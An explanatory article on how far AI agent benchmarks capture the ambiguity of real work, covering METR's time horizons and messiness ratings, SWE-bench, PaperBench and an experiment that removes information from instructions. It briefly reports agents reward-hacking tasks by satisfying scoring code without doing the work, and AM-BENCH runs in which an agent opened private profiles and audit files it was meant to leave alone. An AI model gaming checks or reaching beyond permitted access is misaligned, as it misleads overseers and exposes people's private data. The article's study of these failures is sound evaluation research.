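# How far benchmark tasks for AI agents capture the ambiguity of real research and engineering work

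## What a benchmark task settles before the agent starts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it reads a file, runs a command, and uses the output to choose the next step. A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Researchers run an agent on every task, count the successes, and use the counts to compare models and track progress over the years. AI developers also use these results to help decide what safeguards a new model needs, and forecasters extrapolate from them to estimate when AI might do a month of software work unaided.

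Most benchmark tasks have complete instructions and code that checks the answer. Research and engineering jobs often begin with a vague goal, depend on things nobody wrote down, and end when someone judges the result good enough. How well a high benchmark score predicts performance on such jobs depends on what the task's author decided before the agent started.

### The parts of a test

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, controls how much of the run's record goes to the model, and stops the run at a limit. Kwa, West and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they gave most of their models a plain harness with Python, a command line and very simple handling of long records.

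A score depends on the harness as well as the model. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested two harnesses on the same tasks. The second removed the model's option of finishing early and prompted it to work piece by piece. Under it, OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, which reversed their order.

Each task in HCAST, METR's main suite of software tasks, has instructions, starter resources and a scoring function. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the resources are typically code, data and documentation. The scoring function rates the agent's work with a number between 0 and 1. METR also sets a human baseline by timing skilled people who attempt the same task in the same environment.

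### One request, turned into a task

Suppose a support manager sends a software team a common kind of complaint: "The export is slow for some customers." The engineer must find out a good deal before changing any code, and some of it isn't technical. The table lists the open decisions beside what a benchmark author might write in their place.

| Open in the manager's message | Fixed in the benchmark task |
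|---|---|
| Which export? The product has a spreadsheet download, a PDF report and a nightly feed. | The spreadsheet download, in one named function |
| Which customers, and what do they have in common? | One large account, with a copy of its data supplied |
| How slow is "slow", and what would be fast enough? | 90 seconds now, under 10 seconds required |
| Is the cause in the code, the database, or the customer's own network? | Everything runs on one machine, so the network drops out |
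| What must stay as it is? | The output file and the structure of the database |
| Will a quick patch do, or does the export need a rewrite? | Either, if it passes |
| Is this worth anyone's week? | Yes |
| Who decides that it is finished? | The scoring code |

The author can now write the instructions in four sentences: "The function `export_orders` writes a customer's orders to a file. On the supplied database it takes about 90 seconds. Bring that under 10 seconds on this machine. Do not change the output or the database structure."

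The starting files are the relevant part of the codebase and the copied data, and the tools are a command line and an editor. The author writes a short scoring program that runs the new function three times, takes the median time, compares the output with a stored correct copy, and returns 1 if both the time and the output pass and 0 otherwise.

Four engineers then try the task to set a baseline. One gives up, and the others take 40, 80 and 160 minutes. METR's practice is to drop the failure and take the geometric mean of the successes, here the cube root of 40 × 80 × 160, or 80 minutes. The ordinary average would be 93. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that some people take many times longer than others, and the geometric mean keeps one slow attempt from dominating the result.

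Real baselines are about this sparse. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four attempts per task in METR's suite, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement, so it relied on an expert's estimate. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, in which only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

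Even a small task of this kind takes several rounds to get right. Kwa and colleagues had a person complete every task at least once to make sure the instructions were enough. When METR revised the suite, it still rewrote the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or an agent could easily "reward-hack" the task by satisfying the scoring code without doing the work.

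The finished export task is a fair test of some skills. HCAST contains a real task much like it, in which the agent writes custom graphics-processor code to speed up a Python tool that replays trades on past data. The tool must run thirty times faster and keep all its functions. METR rates the task at eight hours. But an agent could pass the export task every time and still not help the support manager, because the customers who complained were using the PDF report.

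Benchmarks narrow research questions in the same way. Suppose the head of a laboratory complains that fine-tuning experiments (further training of an existing model) take too long. The remedy might be a smaller model, fewer experiments, better data, more hardware or faster code, and choosing among these is a large part of the research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) starts after that choice. Its participants, working with one of two AI models, had eight hours of active working time to cut the runtime of a given fine-tuning script. The study set the script and the measure in advance because it compares how much each model helps, which requires everyone to work on the same task.

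### Four kinds of difficulty

The ambiguity in the manager's message combines at least four separate problems, and an agent could handle one well and another badly.

A goal is *ambiguous* when its wording has several reasonable readings. For example, "the export" could mean any of three features, with nothing in the sentence to show which. The agent can easily resolve this by asking the manager, provided that it notices the ambiguity and has somebody to ask.

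A task is missing context when it lacks a fact needed to reach the goal, even if the goal is clear. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts don't have. Their example is a software package maintainer fixing a bug. The maintainer guesses the cause from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

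The same paper gives a rough estimate of this. METR gave five real issues from its internal code to its usual contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The sample is tiny and comes from one organisation, and the contractors differed from the maintainers in more than context. Still, even a fivefold difference is hard to attribute to noise.

*Unstated constraints.* Perhaps one customer feeds the export into an accounting program that breaks if the columns change order, and nobody thought to mention it. An engineer who lacks context gets stuck or works slowly, and knows it, but one who is unaware of a constraint like this finishes on time and breaks something. Scoring code catches the breakage only if the task's author thought of it, in which case the author will usually have put the constraint in the instructions too.

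*Results that are hard to check.* Even if the agent knows everything the maintainer knows, and the rewritten export is fast and correct, someone still has to read the new code and judge whether the team can maintain it for five years. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a person can tell whether the work is good.

Underspecification is a gap in what the agent has been told, whether an ambiguous goal, missing context or an unstated constraint. It is separate from verifiability, because work done to a complete specification can take days to judge, and a very vague request can have an answer that anyone would recognise at once.

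A clean task leaves out other things too. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Code does all the scoring; no other agents are involved; resources such as money or computing time are rarely tight; a single mistake is rarely fatal; and the environment mostly stays still unless the agent acts on it. Only the scoring belongs among the four difficulties above. The rest concern the world in which the work happens: the colleague who edits the same file on the same afternoon, or the bad release that nobody can take back. (METR's "messiness" ratings count features of both sorts together.)

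### What four benchmarks give the agent

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to giving the agent the original message. Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and users file "issues", meaning bug reports and feature requests. The agent receives the text of one issue, which averages 195 words, and the complete codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must edit the code to resolve the issue. The evaluators then run the project's tests, including at least one that failed before the human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests check that the edit has not broken anything else.

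A SWE-bench task thus keeps a real user's wording, vagueness included, but Jimenez and colleagues filtered which issues became tasks. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects and kept only those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. After discarding cases where no test went from failing to passing, or where the software would not install or run, they had 2,294 tasks. Somebody had therefore understood, fixed and written a test for every issue in the set. An issue could not be included if it ended in a long argument about what the user wanted and produced no code.

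Some vague issues survived the filter. When a vague issue is paired with a strict test, an agent can fail for choosing a reading that the issue allowed. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests among the reasons why OpenAI and the SWE-bench team produced a revised set, SWE-bench Verified. The revision made the scores more trustworthy, partly by removing vagueness that also makes real issues hard.

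Most HCAST tasks start with the instructions, files and scoring function already specified. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, ranging from one-minute questions answerable from Wikipedia to jobs of around 30 hours. A few leave the agent something to infer. In one 56-minute task, the agent must convert data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. The examples are enough to determine the rules, and the scoring code already contains the right answer.

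RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each designed to take an expert about eight hours. In one that Rein described to AXRP, the agent has to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) have been scrambled. It can use whatever mix of data analysis and further training seems promising, but the goal is fixed. Starace and colleagues point out that on most RE-Bench tasks the agent can also use a scoring function while it works. Few researchers can check at any moment how well their project is going.

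PaperBench, from OpenAI, requires more judgement. The agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and must reproduce its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original authors' code. It has a graphics processor, internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models. Published papers leave out details that a replicator needs, and in a workplace the agent would have to get them itself. Starace and colleagues instead provide an addendum of clarifications from each paper's authors, which also marks parts of the paper as out of scope.

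The PaperBench agent does not receive the grading rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what matters most. For each of the 20 papers, the designers and one of the paper's authors spent weeks writing a rubric, a tree of requirements weighted by importance that ends in pass-or-fail items. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these items in total. Another language model does the grading, since no fixed program could. The task is demanding for people. Those with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% on a subset of three papers after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts at each paper.

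### The time horizon

A success rate on its own depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the set. Kwa and colleagues proposed a measure with more everyday meaning, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\bigr)}$$

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and *b* for each agent from its successes and failures across the suite. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, as the definition requires.

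An agent with a two-hour horizon (*h* = 120 minutes) and *b* = 0.6 would have about a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task, because log₂ 120 − log₂ 30 = 2 and *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)). On an eight-hour task, the difference is −2 and the chance is about 23%. On the export task, which takes 80 minutes, the chance is about 59%. The agent would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. That is a fifth of its horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

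The curve is an average over tasks, and single tasks do not follow it closely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the case of GPT-5, with a horizon then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. (GPT-5 is an old model by now; Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, cover the recent ones.)

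The formula also shows how strongly the horizon depends on the human times. If METR had timed people who already knew the material, and they had needed an eighth as long on every task, the fitted horizon would have dropped from two hours to 15 minutes, even with the same agent runs. Smaller choices also affect the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

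### Why designers want clean tasks

METR keeps its tasks self-contained and well specified partly for fairness, so that neither the agent nor the human contractor fails for lack of a fact only an insider would know. If the export task didn't say which export it meant, half the engineers might speed up the wrong one, and their times would depend on luck.

Scoring also needs to be repeatable. METR runs each agent six times per task, about 1,000 runs for a model, and wants the same work to earn the same score each time. That favours subjects where code can do the checking. Rein gives this as one reason METR's tasks are mostly about software. The others are that METR's main worries about AI risk involve software, security and AI research, and that developers put most of their effort there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* observes that work which code can verify also suits reinforcement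 learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, and that progress may have sped up less where checking is harder. If so, the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are also the ones on which models improve fastest.

Cost also constrains benchmark tasks. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper. Their main experiment ran six models three times on each of 20 papers, so grading all 360 attempts by hand would have taken 7,200 hours at 20 hours each. For human baselines, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Kwa and colleagues say they avoided tasks in which a single mistake causes failure, partly because failed human attempts waste money.

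METR acknowledges that its tasks are "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", because most jobs involve other people and standards that no program can score. It also advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. An experienced employee who knows the project would often need less time.

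Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* when he concludes from these admissions that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark. He calls the tasks contrived and the human times inflated, and adds that METR paid its contractors by the hour, which rewards slowness. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time, and Witkin has no measurement of how much the hourly rate lengthened the times. His point about context is stronger, since METR's own five issues support it. Still, the time a contractor takes is a real quantity, which companies buy every day. Reading a contractor's two hours as two hours of an employee's time, however, could easily produce an error of fivefold or more.

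Neither figure includes the work of preparing the task. In the export example, somebody had to phone the customers, find the right function, copy the data and settle on ten seconds, and none of that is in the 80 minutes. Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that people's ability to specify tasks clearly might turn out to be a bottleneck on what AI can speed up.

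## Studies that rate tasks and compare success rates

To test whether messy work is harder for agents, researchers can rate how messy each task in an existing benchmark is and check whether agents fail more often on the messier ones. The agents' runs are already recorded, so only the rating is new work. METR did this in 2025, and other researchers tried versions of it in 2026, with conflicting results.

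### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues chose 16 features that they thought typical of real work and likely to trouble agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for the presence or absence of every feature. A task's messiness score is the number present, so it can run from 0 to 16. METR does not group the features, but they sort fairly easily by subject:

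| Subject | Features that add a point |
|---|---|
| What the agent knows at the start | The scoring criteria hide something that affects the best course of action. Work could meet the stated conditions and still be useless. The agent must gather information it could not have known beforehand. |
| Checking | The task provides no way to check an answer midway. Scoring is not wholly automatic. |
| The surroundings | A limited resource can run out. The starting state is hard to restore. Irreversible mistakes are likely. The environment changes by itself. The effects of the agent's own actions are hard to tell from other causes. An opponent exploits weak play. Several things need coordination in real time. |
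| The agent itself | The agent must modify itself or its tools. It must improve its own general performance. |
| Origin and novelty | The task comes from real life, or represents a real job, without simplification. An unusual constraint makes it much harder. |

Some of the definitions are quite exact. A task gets the point for irreversible mistakes if a practitioner at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the attempt. METR also gives an example of work that meets the stated conditions but is still useless. Asked to train a good small model, someone could hit every stated target with a model that takes a minute to produce each token.

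The export task from the previous section would score 0 or 1. It is a simplified piece of a real problem, the agent can time its own function, and nothing changes while the agent works.

METR's tasks are mostly of this kind. Their mean messiness score is 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details, which would make it messier than any task in the suite.

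Within that range, agents succeed less often on messier tasks. For each task, Kwa and colleagues took the actual success rate, subtracted the rate that the time-horizon curve predicts from the task's length, and compared the difference with the messiness score. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the differences (*R*² = 0.251). If the curve predicts a 60% success rate for a task of average messiness, a task of the same length that is two points messier would have a success rate of about 44%.

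Tasks of "the same length" are tasks that took people the same time, and messiness slows people down too. If a vague task takes a person four hours and a clear version would take two, the curve already predicts a lower success rate for the vague one. The 8.1 points are a further drop beyond the difficulty that agents share with people, so the total effect of messiness on agents is probably larger.

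Applying this figure to the research paper would extend a straight line far beyond the scores it was fitted to, and Kwa and colleagues offer the line only as a rough way to convey the size of the effect. A score of 9 is 5.8 points above the suite's mean and a score of 15 is 11.8 above, so the line would put the agent's success rate 47 to 96 percentage points below what length predicts, leaving nearly every agent at zero on nearly every paper.

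The 8.1-point slope is also open to doubt within the range. METR picked only features that it expected to make tasks harder and that seemed to hurt the models of the day. Kwa and colleagues say this selection probably exaggerates the correlation, and that the score will work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. The score also gives every feature the same weight. Only the three in the table's top row have much to do with what the agent has been told, so the result is weak evidence about ambiguity in particular. An agent that copes perfectly with vague instructions could show the same slope because it runs out of some limited resource.

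A small experiment in the same paper shows that a task that seems messier to people can be easier for an agent. In the original task, the agent searches a set of folders to answer a question about "the AR report". METR made a messier version that didn't name the report and gave the folders random numbers and the files meaningless names. The time people took rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report was actually called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

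### Levels and trends

Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier half and tracked success rates on both over time. Models did worse on the messier half but improved at about the same pace on each. According to a revised version of the paper, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. There was no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

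The original comparison covers models released in 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and o1, and the newest models in the revision are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The parallel trends still matter, because a constant lag on messy tasks would change a forecast much less than slower progress on them would.

Witkin argues that METR's headline should have been the graph in which no model got above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, since METR itself says the messiness features capture ways in which real tasks are harder. But messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. The raw 30% therefore mixes the effects of messiness and length, which the 8.1-point estimate was meant to separate. Witkin also calls the messier half the most realistic, but this is true only relative to the other half.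 No task has a messiness score above 8, so even the messier half is much less messy than writing a research paper. The same objection applies to METR's reassuring trend, which compares clean tasks with slightly less clean ones over about two years.

### A later search for the features that matter

Human time may not capture everything that makes a task hard for an agent. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* (2026), a LessWrong post from members of the company Fulcrum, gives the example of OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, a set of real freelance software jobs, each labelled with the price the client paid. Price turned out to have little to do with difficulty, though it was a plausible measure. The post suggests testing human time as a measure by looking for other properties of tasks that also predict difficulty.

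In a 2026 LessWrong post, Ben Snodin rated METR's tasks and compared agents' success rates on them to try to explain why agents are much stronger at some kinds of work than others. One popular theory is that they do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

Snodin ran the language model GPT-5.4 in the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to grade the task on about 25 features. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent can check its exact score as often as it likes, whether it can recover from any mistake, whether the task is close to what AI companies train on, whether known methods are enough, and whether a team could split up the work.

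Snodin measured difficulty by the residual from the time-horizon curve, which is the gap between a model's actual success rate on a task and the rate its fitted curve predicts. Snodin averaged this residual over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. If a feature affects difficulty beyond its effect on how long the task takes humans, tasks with the feature should have different residuals from tasks without it.

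Snodin found almost no clear effects. The three features named in advance as the most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In the wider set, the only feature to reach significance in the expected direction was whether the agent could solve the task by combining known approaches, and it barely did so, on one of three statistical measures.

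Snodin still believes that agents' strengths are uneven and mostly blames the data and the method. The suite has only automatically graded tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and security, so the contrast may be much stronger outside it. GPT-5.4 may have rated the tasks badly, since some definitions were vague and it had no model solutions to show how much new thinking a task needs, and few of its ratings were spot-checked. Yes-or-no ratings also discard information. The residuals are noisy because they depend on sparse human times, and because a model caught cheating scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. The important features may also combine in ways that no single feature reveals. From reading many runs, Snodin guesses that agents do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step while measuring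 progress.

The null result contradicts METR's less directly than it may seem, because METR tested a sum of features, while Snodin mostly tested features one at a time. Suppose 16 independent features together explain 25% of the variation in difficulty, in equal shares. Each then explains about 1.6%, a correlation of 0.125. With 150 tasks, chance alone commonly produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a test of any one feature would usually miss its effect, though a test of their sum would detect the combined effect.

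Snodin's models are also a year or more newer than most of METR's, and METR had warned that its score would become outdated. Agents may have improved at the things that made tasks messy in 2024, but neither analysis can show this because the two used different features and graders. Snodin's analysis tests theories about checking, training and novelty. None of its features measures whether the instructions are ambiguous or leave out context, so it provides very little evidence about underspecification.

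### Predicting difficulty from a description

Other researchers did get a clear signal from ratings by a language model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. They started from item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, in which the chance that agent *i* solves task *j* is

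$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the agent's ability and *β* the task's difficulty. METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of human time in the place of *β*. Ge and colleagues instead estimated *β* from the record of which agents had solved which tasks. They then tried to predict it for new tasks from 15 features, most of them graded by Claude Opus 4.6, such as how complex the fix is and how easily someone could verify it.

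The score is how often the method rates a randomly chosen successful run as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate scores 72%, and the 15 features raise this to 84%. The gains on the other three benchmarks were between 6 and 9 percentage points.

Some of the features came from the tests and the reference solution, which an agent normally can't see. With features from the problem statement alone, the figure for SWE-bench Verified was still 79%.

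A language model can therefore read a task and usefully estimate how hard it is. Unlike Snodin, however, Ge and colleagues did not control for human time. Complex fixes take people longer, so a feature that measures complexity may only be an indirect measure of length. Ge and colleagues cite separate work that found that *β* rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which makes this quite likely. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a messy two-hour task is harder for an agent than a clean two-hour task.

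### What a clean suite cannot show

If the tasks in a study of this type all contain little ambiguity, it is hard to tell how much ambiguity affects success. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts success rather poorly among professional players because nearly all of them are tall.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let each point of messiness change the success rate by *b* percentage points, let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of messiness scores in the suite, and let *e* be the spread in success rates from all other causes. The size of the correlation between messiness and success is then

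$$r = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + e^2}}$$

In an invented example with *b* = 5 and *e* = 30, each point of messiness lowers success by the same amount whether the tasks are similar or varied. But the correlation is 0.16 in a suite of similar tasks (*s* = 1), where messiness explains less than 3% of the variation, and 0.55 in a varied suite (*s* = 4), where it explains 31%.

That calculation assumes a straight line, and the real relationship might bend. Agents might cope well with a little mess and collapse when there is a lot. Here are two invented worlds, with tasks that all take people equally long:

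| Messiness score | Tasks in the suite | Success if messiness is harmless | Success if a lot of it is ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60% | 62% |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 20 | 60% | 57% |
| 8 | 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 60% | 5% |

With 20 tasks at each score and one run per task, chance typically moves each measured success rate by about 11 percentage points, so results from the suite's 60 tasks could not show which of the two possibilities is true. Results from 20 tasks with a score of 12 would be enough to distinguish them.

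METR's suite is not quite as narrow as this, and its scores varied enough to produce a clear slope. But some features hardly vary across its tasks. Code does all the scoring and no other agents are involved, so the suite can't show what happens when an agent must negotiate with a colleague or satisfy a reviewer. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues more generally that human time needs to be a good enough measure across real tasks, and that a test inside a benchmark is weak evidence of this because part of the problem is getting a wide enough range of tasks.

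The messy tasks in a benchmark also differ from the clean ones in subject, length, quality of scoring and accuracy of the human completion times, and any of these could raise or lower the success rate. Adding more tasks would not solve this problem. To isolate the effect of vague instructions, a researcher has to change only the instructions of a task.

Uneven messiness also affects the time horizon estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the estimate is strongly affected if the tasks at some length happen to be mostly messy or mostly clean. According to the note, the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. This figure reflects only the mix of tasks METR has and doesn't account for the kinds of task missing from it.

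### Why hard-to-grade tasks stay out

*Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), the companion to the post on feature portfolios, argues that benchmark designers systematically leave out "fuzzy" tasks because they are expensive to grade. A task is fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether someone has reached it. The post also argues that long software jobs are fuzzier than short ones. If so, a benchmark's long tasks, which matter most for forecasts, represent real work less well than its short tasks.

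Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of clean eight-hour tasks and 30% of fuzzy tasks of the same length. On a suite where one in ten of these tasks is fuzzy, it would score 75%. If six in ten real eight-hour jobs are fuzzy, it would succeed at 50% of them, so its true time horizon would be eight hours. The horizon estimated from the suite would be well above that, even if the tasks, runs and human times contained no errors. If human time captured all of a task's difficulty, the agent would succeed equally often on clean and fuzzy tasks of the same length, and the share of fuzzy tasks wouldn't matter.

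Training may widen the gap in success rates between clean and fuzzy tasks. Tasks that are easy to check suit both reinforcement learning and benchmarks, so agents get the most practice on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. An agent can also improve its answer to such a task by itself, because it can measure how close it is to a good one.

The point about sampling is hard to dispute, and researchers at Epoch AI hold much the same view. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that benchmarks have to run quickly, regularly and automatically, which limits them to clean, closed-ended tasks, and compares this to searching under a streetlight. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* adds that reasoning-heavy work, such as analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article, also tends to lack a short right answer. It says this is common knowledge in the field, but that the field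 has been slow to act on it.

*Benchmarking Real Work* does not establish the size of the bias, because it doesn't compare results on clean and fuzzy tasks of equal length. It relies on agents' impressive results in mathematics and on MirrorCode, a benchmark with precise, checkable specifications, and on an impression that models do worse when people grade the work. Snodin looked for a similar difference and didn't find one, but only among tasks that code could already grade. As a remedy, *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes collecting fuzzy tasks from engineers' daily work. Its companion post would record several properties of every task, such as the combined cost of the human and AI labour that went into it.

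### Which work the benchmarks cover

If convenience decides which tasks get into benchmarks, they should cover some subjects heavily and others hardly at all. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. They had a language model assign a sample of about 10,000 tasks to areas of work and to skills. When human annotators reviewed 90 of these assignments, agreement was around 90%.

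Computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers, dominate the benchmarks. Management is 88% digital work, which an agent could in principle attempt, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of the examples. Architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. This category covers the design of buildings, machines and circuits rather than software, so the benchmarks include very little engineering from outside the software industry.

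Benchmark tasks also concentrate on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and they rarely involve dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. This is a serious omission for studying ambiguity, because people usually resolve it by asking a colleague.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour areas where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. This fits the selection argument, but the pattern could also arise because AI researchers know software best, because developers expect to sell coding tools or, as at METR, because the main worries about AI risk are in that area. Counting tasks by occupation can't distinguish between these reasons.

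It also cannot show whether a task resembles the job it belongs to. The support manager's complaint about slow exports and the four-sentence task made from it would both count as computing. Wang and colleagues note that many benchmark tasks are simplified and omit important context, and that 27% of the examples need only one skill.

They also compared success rates across the benchmarks, using the number of steps in a task as a measure of complexity. Success in software work fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Among the types of skill, agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to find information and coordinate with others, even in simple tasks. This is consistent with agents having more trouble when a task does not come with everything they need. The comparison is rough because different benchmarks tested different agents, and success on a coordination benchmark would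 also be low if the agent tested on it was weak.

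## Experiments that remove information from the instructions

Researchers can measure how vague instructions affect an agent's performance by giving it the same task twice, once with complete instructions and once with some information removed. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026. Agents usually did much worse with incomplete instructions, but how much worse depended heavily on whether they could find the missing information elsewhere and whether anyone answered their questions.

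### One task, seven versions

The largest of these experiments, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), adapts 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from Harness-Bench, a benchmark for comparing harnesses. The tasks are practical jobs such as repairing software, filling in forms and summarising logs. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which information about the goal (what to produce), the context (which files, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do) is either ambiguous or missing.

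Huang and colleagues ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. Each version got three attempts of up to five minutes each, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

All seven versions of a task share one answer key, taken from the version with full instructions. A run is successful if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result and took certain required steps, and compliant if the agent kept to the constraints, including any missing from its instructions.

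In one task, the agent sets up a shared directory with the right access permissions. It must list its tools, read the policy, create the directory, apply the permissions and run a validation check, without opening a private user profile or an audit file. Huang and colleagues describe runs of three incomplete versions:

- *Goal missing.* GLM-5.3 listed the tools, read the policy, and asked which permissions and what final action the user wanted. Nobody replied, so the run was incomplete.
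- *Context ambiguous.* DeepSeek V4 Flash took four of the five steps but never ran the validation check. It broke no rule, but the run was incomplete.
- *Constraints ambiguous.* DeepSeek V4 Flash, in another harness, finished the whole job but opened both the private profile and the audit file. The run was complete and non-compliant.

All three runs count as failures, although the agent that asked a question did what a sensible employee would. The averages over all models and harnesses are below. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and their number roughly determines the cost of a run.

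| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
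| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the context cut it by 51.3 points. They also added 66,600 tokens per run, a 62% increase, probably because agents searched for and compared possible sources. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points.

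The constraint result is the most worrying for anyone who delegates work to an agent, because the job looks finished when it comes back, as in the export task with the unmentioned accounting program.

However, the 0% success rate with missing constraints is partly due to how the test is written. In a task about scheduling a customer meeting, the complete instructions forbid the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data. The version with missing constraints removes the warnings and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice fails. The ambiguous version is somewhat fairer because it still forbids clearly secret material, but its tool descriptions present the forbidden files as part of the submission process, which is closer to a trap than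 to a manager's oversight.

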